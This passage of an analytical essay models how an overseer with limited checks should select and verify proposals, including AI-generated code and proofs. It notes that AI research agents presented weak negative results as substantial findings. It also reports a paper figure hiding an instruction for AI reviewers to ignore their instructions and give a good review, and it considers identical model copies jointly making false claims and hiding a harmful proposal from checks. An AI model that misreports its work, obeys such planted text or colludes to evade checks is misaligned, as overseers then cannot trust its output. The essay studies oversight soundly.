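Checking in stages is a less serious complication. An inspector might take a quick first look at a proposal before deciding whether to examine it fully. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a multistage version in which the best rule still uses a reservation value for each stage. *Combinatorial Markov Search* (2025) contrasts such versions with optional checking, which is NP-hard.

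### Choosing a set of proposals

*The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization* (Singla, 2017) extends Weitzman's problem to a principal who accepts several proposals, but only in permitted sets. The principal must again check every proposal it accepts. Singla's method first labels each unchecked proposal with its reservation value. The principal then repeatedly considers the proposal with the highest label among those it could still add. If the proposal is unchecked, the principal checks it and replaces its label with its true type. If the proposal is already checked, the principal accepts it.

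This rule is optimal for a matroid, where greedy choice works. For other lists of permitted sets, Singla starts with a greedy method that adds one proposal at a time and never removes any. If that method always gets at least a share α of the best total when information is free, Singla can turn it into a rule that gets at least the same share when checks cost money.

The result requires the worth of a set to be the sum of its members' types, plus a term that doesn't depend on the types. Singla shows that if proposals can overlap, so that each adds less when others are already in the set, no efficient method can guarantee much more than a share of 1/√n. This is true even if the principal knows every value in advance and only the costs remain.

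In the running example with c = 0.08, all three reservation values are 0.6. The principal checks two agents and accepts both if both are above 0.6. Otherwise it checks the third and accepts the best two. The capped types average 0.42 each, and the lowest of the three averages 0.2436, so the payoff is 3 × 0.42 − 0.2436, about 1.016. This is only slightly better than a lottery because the principal spends so much on checks.

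The principal does better if checks are optional. Working backwards from the last check gives the best rule:

- Check one agent. If its type is below 0.4, reject it and accept the other two unchecked.
- Otherwise check a second agent. If the lower of the two types is below 0.4, reject that agent and accept the third unchecked. If both types are above 0.6, accept both.
- If the lower type is between 0.4 and 0.6, check the third agent as well and reject the worst of the three.

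| Rule (three agents, two goods, c = 0.08) | Average total of the winners' types | Average number of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| No claims, must check every winner | 1.244 | 2.84 | 1.016 |
| No claims, checks optional | 1.218 | 1.80 | 1.074 |
| Claims, two favoured agents | 1.224 | 0.96 | 1.148 |

With claims, the principal picks slightly better winners than under the best rule without them, and makes about half as many checks. Claims also raise the highest cost at which any checking is worthwhile here from 0.125, where t* and σ meet, to 0.5.

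Backward induction soon becomes impractical for larger problems with optional checks. The principal may also want to leave several proposals unchecked, which makes the committing rules too numerous to try them all. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) avoids this search by randomizing. The principal labels each proposal separately at random, as either "never check" or "check before accepting", with a probability that depends only on that proposal's distribution and checking cost. The principal then applies Singla's method.

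The method works best when the principal wants to buy a set of items as cheaply as possible. For a matroid, its average total cost is then at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. A principal who chooses proposals for their worth is guaranteed only half of the best possible payoff. Scully and Doval call this disappointing, since choosing between the two extreme rules by coin toss guarantees the same for a single good. They report that a follow-up by Chawla and colleagues, also from 2024, raises the guarantee to 0.582 for matroids. In the running example, the better of the two extreme rules already earns 95% of the best payoff without claims, so results in ordinary cases may be much better than these guarantees.

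### Separate limits on checks and acceptances

An inspection team may be able to make only k checks, or only one at each site, while a different constraint limits which proposals can go ahead together. Gupta and Nagarajan (2013), in *A Stochastic Probing Problem with Applications*, study problems with both kinds of constraint. Each proposal is good with a known probability and otherwise worthless. An outer constraint limits which proposals the principal can check, and an inner constraint limits which it can accept. Checks are free, but the principal must accept any proposal that a check shows to be good.

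One example is a dating agency. It can estimate how likely two users are to get on but finds out only by sending them on a date. A couple who get on leave the agency together, and a user gives up after a certain number of failed dates.

Because acceptance is compulsory, the order of checks matters even though they cost nothing. Suppose the principal has one place and can check both of two proposals. One is good with probability 90% and worth 1 if good, while the other is good with probability 20% and worth 3 if good. Checking the riskier proposal first yields 1.32 on average, but checking the safer one first yields only 0.96, because it usually takes the only place.

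The guarantees depend on how far the constraints are from being matroids. In a q-system, if the principal keeps adding proposals from any pool until no more fit, it ends up with at least 1/q as many proposals as there are in the largest permitted set from that pool. A matroid is a 1-system, and the constraint that each person can be in at most one pair is a 2-system. In the table, the inner constraint is an a-system and the outer one is a b-system.

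| Problem | Guaranteed share of the best payoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Priced checks, must check every winner, matroid | 1 | Singla |
| The same, q-system | 1/q | Singla |
| The same, proposals of different sizes and one budget | 1/2 | Singla |
| Priced checks, one place, checked proposals form a b-system | 1/(3(b + 1)) | Singla |
| Compulsory acceptance, good proposals all worth the same | 1/(a + b) | Gupta and Nagarajan |
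| Compulsory acceptance, different worths | A fixed fraction of 1/(a + b)² | Gupta and Nagarajan |

When all good proposals are worth the same, the principal only has to check proposals from most to least likely to be good, skipping any that the constraints rule out. When good proposals are worth different amounts, Gupta and Nagarajan use a linear program to improve the last guarantee to a fixed fraction of 1/(a + b) if the two constraints are intersections of a and b matroids, respectively. According to *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025), later work reaches the full 1/(a + b) in that case. *Submodular Stochastic Probing on Matroids* (Adamczyk, Sviridenko and Ward, 2013) allows the accepted proposals to overlap in value and guarantees (1 − 1/e)/(a + b + 1).

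A cap of k checks and a cap of m acceptances are both matroid constraints, so a = b = 1. The principal is then guaranteed half the best payoff with compulsory acceptance, or about 21% if proposals overlap. For Singla's principal, who pays for checks and has one place to fill, a cap on the number of checks reduces the guarantee to one sixth. Each guarantee is a share of the payoff from the best rule that faces the same limits and has no claims to rely on.

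### What claims add

The running example shows how much a principal loses when it can't use claims. Suppose checks are free but limited to k. With one check and no claims, the total is 1.125, the same as when agents arrive one at a time. With two checks, the principal compares the two known types with the third agent's average of 0.5 and rejects the agent with the lowest value. That lowest value averages (1 − 0.5³)/3, or about 0.292, so the total is 1.5 − 0.292 = 1.208.

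| Checks (three agents, two goods) | Without claims | With claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 1.223 |
| 2 | 1.208 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

The figure of 1.223 comes from the merit-with-guarantee rule for a hard cap of one check. One check with claims achieves more than two without them, because the threat of being checked keeps all three agents honest.

The gap is wider in a large pool. With 100 proposals and 30 places, each of the first 60 checks without claims adds 0.125 on average, because a proposal found to be below average can be replaced with an unchecked one.

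| Checks (100 proposals, 30 places) | Without claims | With claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.25 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 22.8 |
| 30 | 18.75 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

The principal would need 35 checks without claims to match 10 with them, and would have to check all 100 proposals to match 30.

These comparisons assume that proposers know what their proposals are worth to the principal and respond to the threat of rejection. If they don't respond, relying on claims can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose all three agents in the running example claim to be type 1, the top type, whatever their true types, and the principal follows the merit-with-guarantee rule. It accepts one agent unchecked, checks another and rejects it for lying. Even if it then gives the free place to the third agent, it gets only 1.00 on average, compared with 1.125 if it had ignored the claims and used its check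 to learn. If either all the agents respond or all claim the top type, the principal should rely on claims only if it thinks the agents are more than about 56% likely to respond.

Proposers who don't know the exact value of their proposals may give honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. A principal who rejects every proposal that falls short of its claim will then punish bad luck along with lying. If the estimates are honest anyway, the principal doesn't need to threaten rejection. It can use each estimate to update its view of that proposal's distribution and then apply the search rules above. The problem is harder when a proposer has a rough idea of its proposal's worth and also a reason to exaggerate. A check then has to both reveal the proposal's value and deter exaggeration, and neither the search rules nor the rules for separate agents are designed for that.

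A principal that doesn't rely on claims at least has no commitment problem. It makes each check because the result might change its decision, so it has no promise to keep and no reason to hide what it has found.

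## Whether AI-generated proposals fit the assumptions

Rules that rely on claims require whoever makes a proposal to know what it is worth and to respond to the threat of rejection. An AI system may not meet these requirements, and the person who submits its work may not either. The theory also assumes that the overseer can't check everything, and recent evidence supports this assumption well.

### Review is already scarce

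In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

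| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and handled the extra work by approving twice as many without comment. If a comment is a fair sign of a real check, each reviewer behaved almost as if there were a fixed limit on how many checks they could do each month.

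He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that growing volume dilutes the measure, which also misses incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. In the sample studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Across 224 organizations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors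 use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code.

Mathematicians faced the problem more suddenly in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but experts have to read the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one expert told The Verge that even going through the roughly 40-page document of summaries was overwhelming.

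A thorough check can take days even for the most qualified reviewer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Grading took so much expert time that the study could cover only two papers.

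The curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, had paid for reports of security flaws since 2019. It stopped in January 2026, probably because unusable AI reports had become too common, according to heise online's *curl*. It now accepts reports on GitHub but doesn't pay for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, complained in a post excerpted in LWN's *Stenberg* that worthless reports sometimes took a long time to debunk.

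### Who wants the proposal accepted

Agents in the theory want the good whatever their type. Some of curl's reporters fit this description. Stenberg describes people who turn whatever they find into a critical vulnerability and then argue for it at length. In another LWN article, he remarks that every report arrives labelled critical, which makes the label useless.

Authors of scientific papers have also tried to influence the check itself. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a figure with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its other instructions and write a favourable review. The instruction was in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

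But a reward for acceptance doesn't always lead people to pad their work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, even though developers could have met the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. Each developer's output rose when that developer began using AI, and changed little at the date of the announcement.

In all these cases, a person has the motive. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't act as though they cared much about acceptance. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. Training could change this, since rewarding a system whenever reviewers approve its work teaches it to seek approval. For now, the premise seems reasonable for people who submit AI-generated work for a reward, but uncertain for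 the systems themselves.

### Whether the proposer knows what it has

A claim can help the overseer only if the proposer knows something the overseer doesn't. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents asked AI reviewers for comments throughout. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts found later. So the agents had some information about their papers' low worth before any expert looked. Yet they mostly responded by adding caveats, and still presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

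This is limited evidence of self-knowledge because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test of calibration (whether work a system rates as 80% likely to be right is right 80% of the time) would need many proposals of varying quality and an expert grade for each.

OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that a proposer can know little about whether its own proposals are correct. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran their own AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. OpenAI had already noted in *Our First Proof submissions*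 (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

People can also misjudge what a system has done. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, the model had found only published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. The researchers admitted the mistake. The manager overstated the result, but probably didn't lie in the way the theory describes.

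An overseer could ask for a probability instead of a yes-or-no claim and then compare the stated probabilities with the results of its checks. If two proposers both say their proposals are 80% likely to be right, but the true figure is 80% for the honest one and 60% for the other, the overseer needs many checks to tell them apart.

| Proposals checked | Overseer objects if at most | Honest proposer wrongly accused | Overclaimer escapes |
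|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 are right | 12% | 38% |
| 50 | 35 are right | 6% | 5% |

With 10 checks, the overseer can hardly tell the two apart. It could combine results from several batches, but only if the system stays the same between them.

### Whether rejection deters

The only penalty in the basic models is losing the good, which was too weak to deter curl's reporters. LWN recounts how Stenberg added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, and people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned some reporters, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. Shutting out all AI-assisted reports would also have excluded good ones. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred that led to corrections.

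The theory also assumes a fixed number of proposals, so a rejected proposer can't send more. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its release came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland regards this claim as unverified until others can use the model. But even if each paper took several attempts, producing another would cost little compared with paying for an expert's time.

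Cheap submissions undermine the lottery that keeps separate proposers honest. In the earlier pool of 100 proposals, with 30 places and 10 checks, each weak proposal had a 20% chance of acceptance and the accepted proposals were worth about 19.4 in total. Now suppose someone adds 100 worthless proposals. The guarantee φ falls to (30 − 10)/200 = 0.1, and the overseer accepts the top 11.1 proposals for certain. The accepted proposals are then worth

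11.1 × 0.944 + 88.9 × 0.1 × 0.444 ≈ 14.4

The worthless proposals take 10 of the 30 places on average. The overseer would have done better with a plain lottery among the original 100, which is worth 15.

A developer that submits work under its own name has more at stake. After OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This resembles the forfeiture that can discipline a single proposer with many claims. Such a penalty works less well if the developer can hide its failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can send many AI-generated papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved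 ones too.

Rejection affects the AI system itself only if somebody uses the result to train it or give it new instructions. The threat of rejection therefore works only if the developer cares about the overseer's decision and can change what the system claims.

### Correctness is only part of worth

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from its assumptions, but it may still be unimportant or already known. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Similarly, the solutions GPT-5 found in the Erdős episode could be correct without being new.

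The overseer can rely on its own estimate of a result's importance, as it can for other facts that no check can uncover. Proposers then can't gain by exaggerating importance, but the overseer also can't learn from a proposer who knows that a result matters.

Formal proofs make some proposals much easier to check than others, and the favoured-agent rule puts those proposals at a disadvantage. For a uniformly distributed type, a Lean proof that reduced the checking cost c from 0.08 to 0.01 would lower the critical net value from 0.32 to about 0.13. A developer that understood the rule might therefore leave the proof out.

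Expert judgements of worth are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that the reliability of human oversight also needs to be established.

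In a large pool, occasional misses do limited damage. Suppose each check misses a false claim with probability d but never fails an honest proposer. To deter lies about being in the top group, the overseer must then check each top proposal with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − d) instead of 1 − φ. Ten checks that miss 10% of false claims therefore deter as well as nine perfect ones, and the total in the example with 100 proposals falls only from 19.4 to 19.0. But if checks miss more than about 22% of false claims, the required probability exceeds 1, so even checking every top proposal would not deter these lies.

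### Copies that make the same mistakes

Proposals from one AI model are unlikely to have the independent types that the theory assumes. For example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper.

Different models can also fail in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This was only one run, but it suggests that an overseer can't assume that two systems will fail independently just because different companies built them.

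Shared errors are a particular problem when AI systems do the checking. If five reviewers each made a mistake 20% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five made the same mistakes, the vote would still be wrong 20% of the time. Nie and colleagues had one model grade each mathematical solution up to 64 times. Extra votes helped at first, but the share of bad solutions the model could catch soon levelled off. More votes from the same model reduce random error but don't correct mistakes it makes consistently.

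Correlation between types doesn't necessarily encourage lying. Under the merit-with-guarantee rule in the running example, lying helps only when both rivals are strong. If copies of one model tend to be weak together, a weak copy is more likely to face weak rivals. Suppose this raises the chance that both rivals are below the upper cutoff from about 20% to 40%, and lowers the chance that both are above it from 30% to 10%. If the chances of winning in each case stay the same, a weak copy wins about 47% of the time if it is honest and only 26% if it lies.

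The greater danger is that copies will also make the same false claims, since a copy that decides to exaggerate has good reason to expect the others to as well. If audits are scarce, identical copies could, without communicating, reach the equilibrium Das and colleagues describe in which everyone lies.

Correlation can also make checks more informative, because an error in one paper is a reason to look at every paper that depends on it. The rules for independent types don't use this information.

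### What a check costs

In the theory, the cost of a check is fixed and known. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average review took roughly 12% longer after a developer adopted AI. This is elapsed time, so it may reflect longer queues as well as harder reviews, but the code changes were also larger. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows that costs can also fall. In user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer, a new way of presenting the agent's actions reduced the time people spent finding errors. Earlier designs that focused on the agent's steps gave useful context but could also make people trust the agent too readily.

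When the overseer pays for each check, a wrong estimate of the cost matters little. In the example with two agents and one good, the best cutoff is 0.4 if a check costs 0.08 and 0.566 if it costs 0.16. If the true cost is 0.16, using a cutoff of 0.4 reduces the payoff only from 0.567 to 0.560. Harder checks do more harm when reviewing time is fixed. If each check takes twice as long, the overseer can make only 10 checks instead of 20, and the total in the example with 100 proposals falls from 22.8 to 19.4.

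AI review makes a first look at proposals less work, which probably explains how the software company coped with the extra volume. But hidden instructions like the one Retraction Watch described can manipulate the review, and it can miss errors that the reviewer and the proposer both tend to make.

### Models of AI oversight with limited checks

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 treat oversight of AI as costly verification, and the closest ones each cover part of the problem. Nie and colleagues come closest to modelling scarce expert review. They use an AI filter to discard proposals before experts see them, and limit how many valid proposals it may lose. If a share p of proposals is valid, and the filter discards a share a of the invalid ones and a share b of the valid ones, then the number of proposals that experts read for each valid one they find is

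1 + (1 − p)(1 − a)/(p·(1 − b))

Their filter first searches the whole solution and smaller pieces of it for possible errors, then checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They tested it on problems with known answers, deliberately using weak models. The table applies their results for research-level problems to a pool in which 5% of proposals are valid and the filter may wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones.

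| Filter | Invalid proposals discarded | Proposals read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 |
| Repeated votes by one model | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Two-step filter | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| Two-step filter with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Proposers in this model don't choose what to claim. If they learned how the filter worked, they might write proposals that pass it, and the figures would then be too optimistic.

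*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also assumes a fixed capacity for human review. It argues that more accurate AI systems may not reduce the review load, because people may submit more as the error rate falls. Its proposed design limits how much work enters review and makes large submissions expensive, without judging whether any submission is correct.

Several economic models add strategic behaviour but change another assumption. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal can pay for a closer inspection after a first look at the outcome, but can also pay the agent for good results. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), the principal can accept an option either unseen or after a costly inspection, as in Doval's search problem. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) has several identical goods and more agents than goods, but the agents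 compete through costly signals. If AI makes such signals easy to produce, the overseer may have to rely on checks instead. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites the 2014 favoured-agent model, so research on AI-assisted applications has at least begun to draw on research on costly checks.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can either do a task by hand or give it to an AI system and choose how carefully to check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The institution cares more about success than the worker does, but can't control how much the worker checks.

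With the paper's default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. Suppose that effort cost is 2.5 when the worker does the task by hand.

| Choice | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 2.00 | 6.75 |
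| Use AI and check nothing | 3.10 | 4.90 |

A worker who is poor at finding errors will use AI and check nothing, because any amount of checking takes more effort than it is worth.

Small differences in checking ability can also cause abrupt changes in how much workers delegate. If doing the task by hand costs only 1, a worker just below a threshold of checking ability does everything by hand, while one just above it gives every task to the AI system and catches about 35% of its errors. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on the particular cost and detection functions. If an institution raises its reviewers' ability a little, they may therefore delegate much more. In this example, the institution's payoff falls slightly near the threshold, from 7.2 to 7.0.

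## Choosing which AI proposals to check and accept

When checks are limited, the best rules found so far all accept some proposals unchecked. This works in those models because no proposal does harm. Erlanson and Kleiner assume types between 0 and 1, and Taori's results also require nonnegative values. But an AI-generated proposal can be worse than nothing, as when a code change opens a security hole. An overseer who can leave places empty therefore has to decide first whether to accept any unchecked proposals.

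### Whether to accept anything unchecked

Take the pool of 100 proposals with 30 places and 10 checks, and subtract b from every uniform value, so that accepting a proposal is worth between −b and 1 − b. Suppose the overseer accepts a share φ of the proposals by lot. The others compete for a further share κ of places, and the overseer checks every winner. In a large pool this simple rule does as well as the best one, and its value per proposal is

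φ·(1/2 − b) + κ·(1 − κ/(2(1 − φ)) − b)

The first term is the worth of the proposals drawn by lot and the second is the worth of the checked winners. Starting from φ = 0, a small lottery raises the total only if

1/2 − b > κ²/2

The left-hand side is the average proposal's worth, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from removing a random proposal from the competition for checked places. That proposal would have won a checked place with probability κ, and its replacement is worse by κ/2 on average, so the expected loss is κ²/2. With 10 checks for 100 proposals, this is only 0.005, so unchecked acceptance is worthwhile if the average proposal is worth more than that.

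| b | Worth of an average proposal | Accept 10, all checked | Accept 30, with 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

With b = 0.2, a fifth of the proposals do harm, but the overseer should still fill all 30 places. With unlimited places, it would accept about 97 of the 100 proposals. With b = 0.6, filling the 20 unchecked places would do more harm than good, so the overseer should leave them empty. It should rarely fill only some of the unchecked places, because the average value of a proposal hardly changes as the lottery grows.

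If the overseer can tell which kinds of proposal could do harm, it can make this decision separately for each kind. For instance, it might accept documentation changes at random but check every change to a login system. The overseer has to assign the categories itself, because a proposer would otherwise label every change as documentation to avoid checks.

### When harm is rare but severe

The average value of a small sample is a poor guide when most of the harm comes from a few proposals. Suppose 99% of proposals are worth between 0 and 1 as before, but the other 1% each cause a loss of 50. The true average is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 50 = −0.005, so the overseer shouldn't accept anything unchecked. But if it checks 10 proposals at random, it will find no harmful ones about 90% of the time and will probably estimate the average at around 0.5. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of proposals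 are harmful, it would need to check 299 at random without finding a harmful one, which would take 30 batches at 10 checks each.

It would learn even less from checks made under the rules that rely on claims. Those checks go to proposals with high claimed values, and nobody examines the proposals accepted by lot.

The formula also lets several useful acceptances offset a bad one, which is wrong if the damage is irreversible. Copies of one model may share a flaw, so losses may occur together. Someone may also submit harmful proposals deliberately. If 20 of 100 proposals are accepted by lot, a proposer with ten harmful ones has about a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted. I would therefore treat the condition on the average as necessary but not sufficient for unchecked acceptance.

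### Whether to rely on claims

Relying on claims gets more value from each check. In the pool of 100 with b = 0 and ten checks, the large-pool formula gives a total of about 19.4 with claims, compared with 16.25 without them. But this requires proposers to know what their proposals are worth and to respond to the threat of rejection, and there is little evidence that AI systems do either.

How much the overseer loses by wrongly relying on claims depends on whether it refills the places of rejected proposals. Suppose every proposer claims the top type regardless, so all ten checks expose false claims. If the overseer refills those ten places by lot, it gets 15 in total, and relying on claims is worthwhile if proposers are at least 29% likely to respond. If it leaves them empty, it gets only 10, and proposers must be at least 67% likely to respond.

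The decision is easier when b = 0.6 because the overseer accepts only what it has checked, so false claims can waste its checks but can't get a harmful proposal accepted. Relying on claims gives a total of 3.5 if proposers respond and zero if they don't. Ten random inspections give 0.8, so relying on claims gives a higher total on average if the chance of a response is above 23%.

### One source or several

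Proposals from copies of one model, submitted by one developer, can be treated as a single proposer's batch. The overseer can then use the result that two random checks deter lying if the proposer loses everything when a check finds a false claim. Suppose the 100 proposals come from five developers with 20 each, and b = 0.6. The overseer asks each developer to name its proposals above 0.7, checks two of them at random, and accepts the whole list if both claims are true. On average, the developers name 30 proposals worth 7.5 in total, compared with 3.5 if the overseer treats every proposal as a separate agent.

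These premises are hard to meet. The overseer must know which proposals share a source, and the developer must care about losing the batch and judge its own work accurately. If 10% of the developer's claims are honest mistakes, two checks will void an honest batch 19% of the time.

Forfeiture works fairly well against a careless developer, since one that names proposals at random will pass both checks only 9% of the time. It works badly against a developer, or a system, that wants one particular harmful proposal accepted. If that proposal is hidden among five good ones, two checks will miss it two thirds of the time. If this is a realistic risk, the overseer should go back to checking everything it accepts.

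### Limits on combinations

If only some combinations of proposals can go ahead, the best rule under a hard cap of k checks is mostly unknown. However, an overseer who accepts nothing unchecked can pick the permitted set of at most k proposals with the highest total claims and check all of them. As before, this requires that the value of a set is the sum of its proposals' values, and that the selection method never penalizes a proposer for making a higher claim.

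An overseer may also want to set a limit of its own, such as accepting no more than five unchecked proposals from any one AI model. In the additive models, this limit has no benefit because it doesn't change the average. It makes sense only if twenty failures at once are more than twenty times as bad as one, which is plausible for software that many people depend on.

### Whether to wait for a batch

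If waiting does no harm, comparing all the proposals before deciding is never worse than deciding on each one as it arrives. How much it helps depends on the first decision. In the running example with one check, deciding on arrival loses 44% of the check's benefit, mainly because honesty depended on an unpredictable lottery.

That problem disappears if the overseer checks everything it accepts. Suppose there are three proposals, one place, one check and b = 0.6. An overseer who sees all three proposals before choosing gets 0.182 on average. An overseer who must answer each proposal before seeing the next should accept the first only if its type is above 0.731, the second above 0.680 and the third above 0.6. This gets 0.167 on average, so answering immediately keeps 92% of the value. But an early false claim uses up the only check, so this rule can easily fail if proposers lose nothing by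 making false claims.

### The objection that lotteries accept weak proposals

A lottery accepts weak proposals by design. In the pool of 100 with b = 0, the proposals chosen by lottery under the best rule have an average type of 0.44, while the overseer rejects better ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review less weight could also reduce public trust in funders and frustrate researchers who want awards to be based on merit.

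Without the lottery, weak proposers gain by lying, so the overseer can no longer tell which proposals are better. Suppose it accepts the 30 highest claims and checks 10 of them, and everyone claims the top type. It then rejects the 10 it checks and keeps 20 average proposals worth 10 in total, compared with 19.4 with the lottery.

But this reply only justifies the lottery over other ways of filling the same 30 places. The overseer could instead accept only 10 proposals and check them all, so that nobody gains by lying and no weak proposal is accepted. I think the objection is right when b = 0.6. When b = 0.2, accepting only 10 would give up almost half the value to avoid some proposals the overseer would rather reject.

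If the overseer accepts fewer proposals, weak proposers get nothing whether they lie or not, so they have no positive reason to be honest. If a check occasionally misses a false claim, they have a reason to lie, and generating another claim with AI takes very little effort. The overseer would need a fee, a ban or a limit on submissions to avoid using its ten checks on claims that have little chance of being accepted.

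A quick automated test can also help. Suppose b = 0.6 and the test reliably removes every harmful proposal but can't rank the others. About 40 proposals remain, worth between 0 and 0.4. The overseer can accept 20 of them by lottery and let the other 20 compete for 10 checked places, which raises the total value from 3.5 to 7.0. The lottery no longer needs to include the weakest proposals, because false claims can't get them past the test. If the test misses rare but severe harm, however, the earlier problem returns.

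### Partial lotteries at research funders

Research funders already use something like a screen followed by a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation and others followed. Fang and Casadevall (2016) made an early case for the method in *Research Funding*, arguing that review panels can't accurately rank good proposals.

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, has used a partial lottery for its small grants since 2022. Its Fellows assess every application against a quality threshold, and the applications that pass enter a draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The share going to people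 outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or working independently, rose from 85% to 87%. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it can't yet say how the research turned out.

Applications also rose by about 70%, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, but Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships that had no such change and attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch to partial randomisation. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists indiscriminate applications among the objections to random funding, but the figures don't settle whether that happened here. About 60% of applicants have passed the threshold in each round, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, but that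 share of the latest round is about 660 applicants, more than the total number who applied before the lottery.

This scheme is almost the reverse of the optimal merit-with-guarantee rule, which accepts the strongest claims outright and enters the weak ones in a lottery. The British Academy rejects weak applications and holds a lottery among the strong ones. Its threshold check is the only deterrent to exaggeration, and the academy has to check every application.

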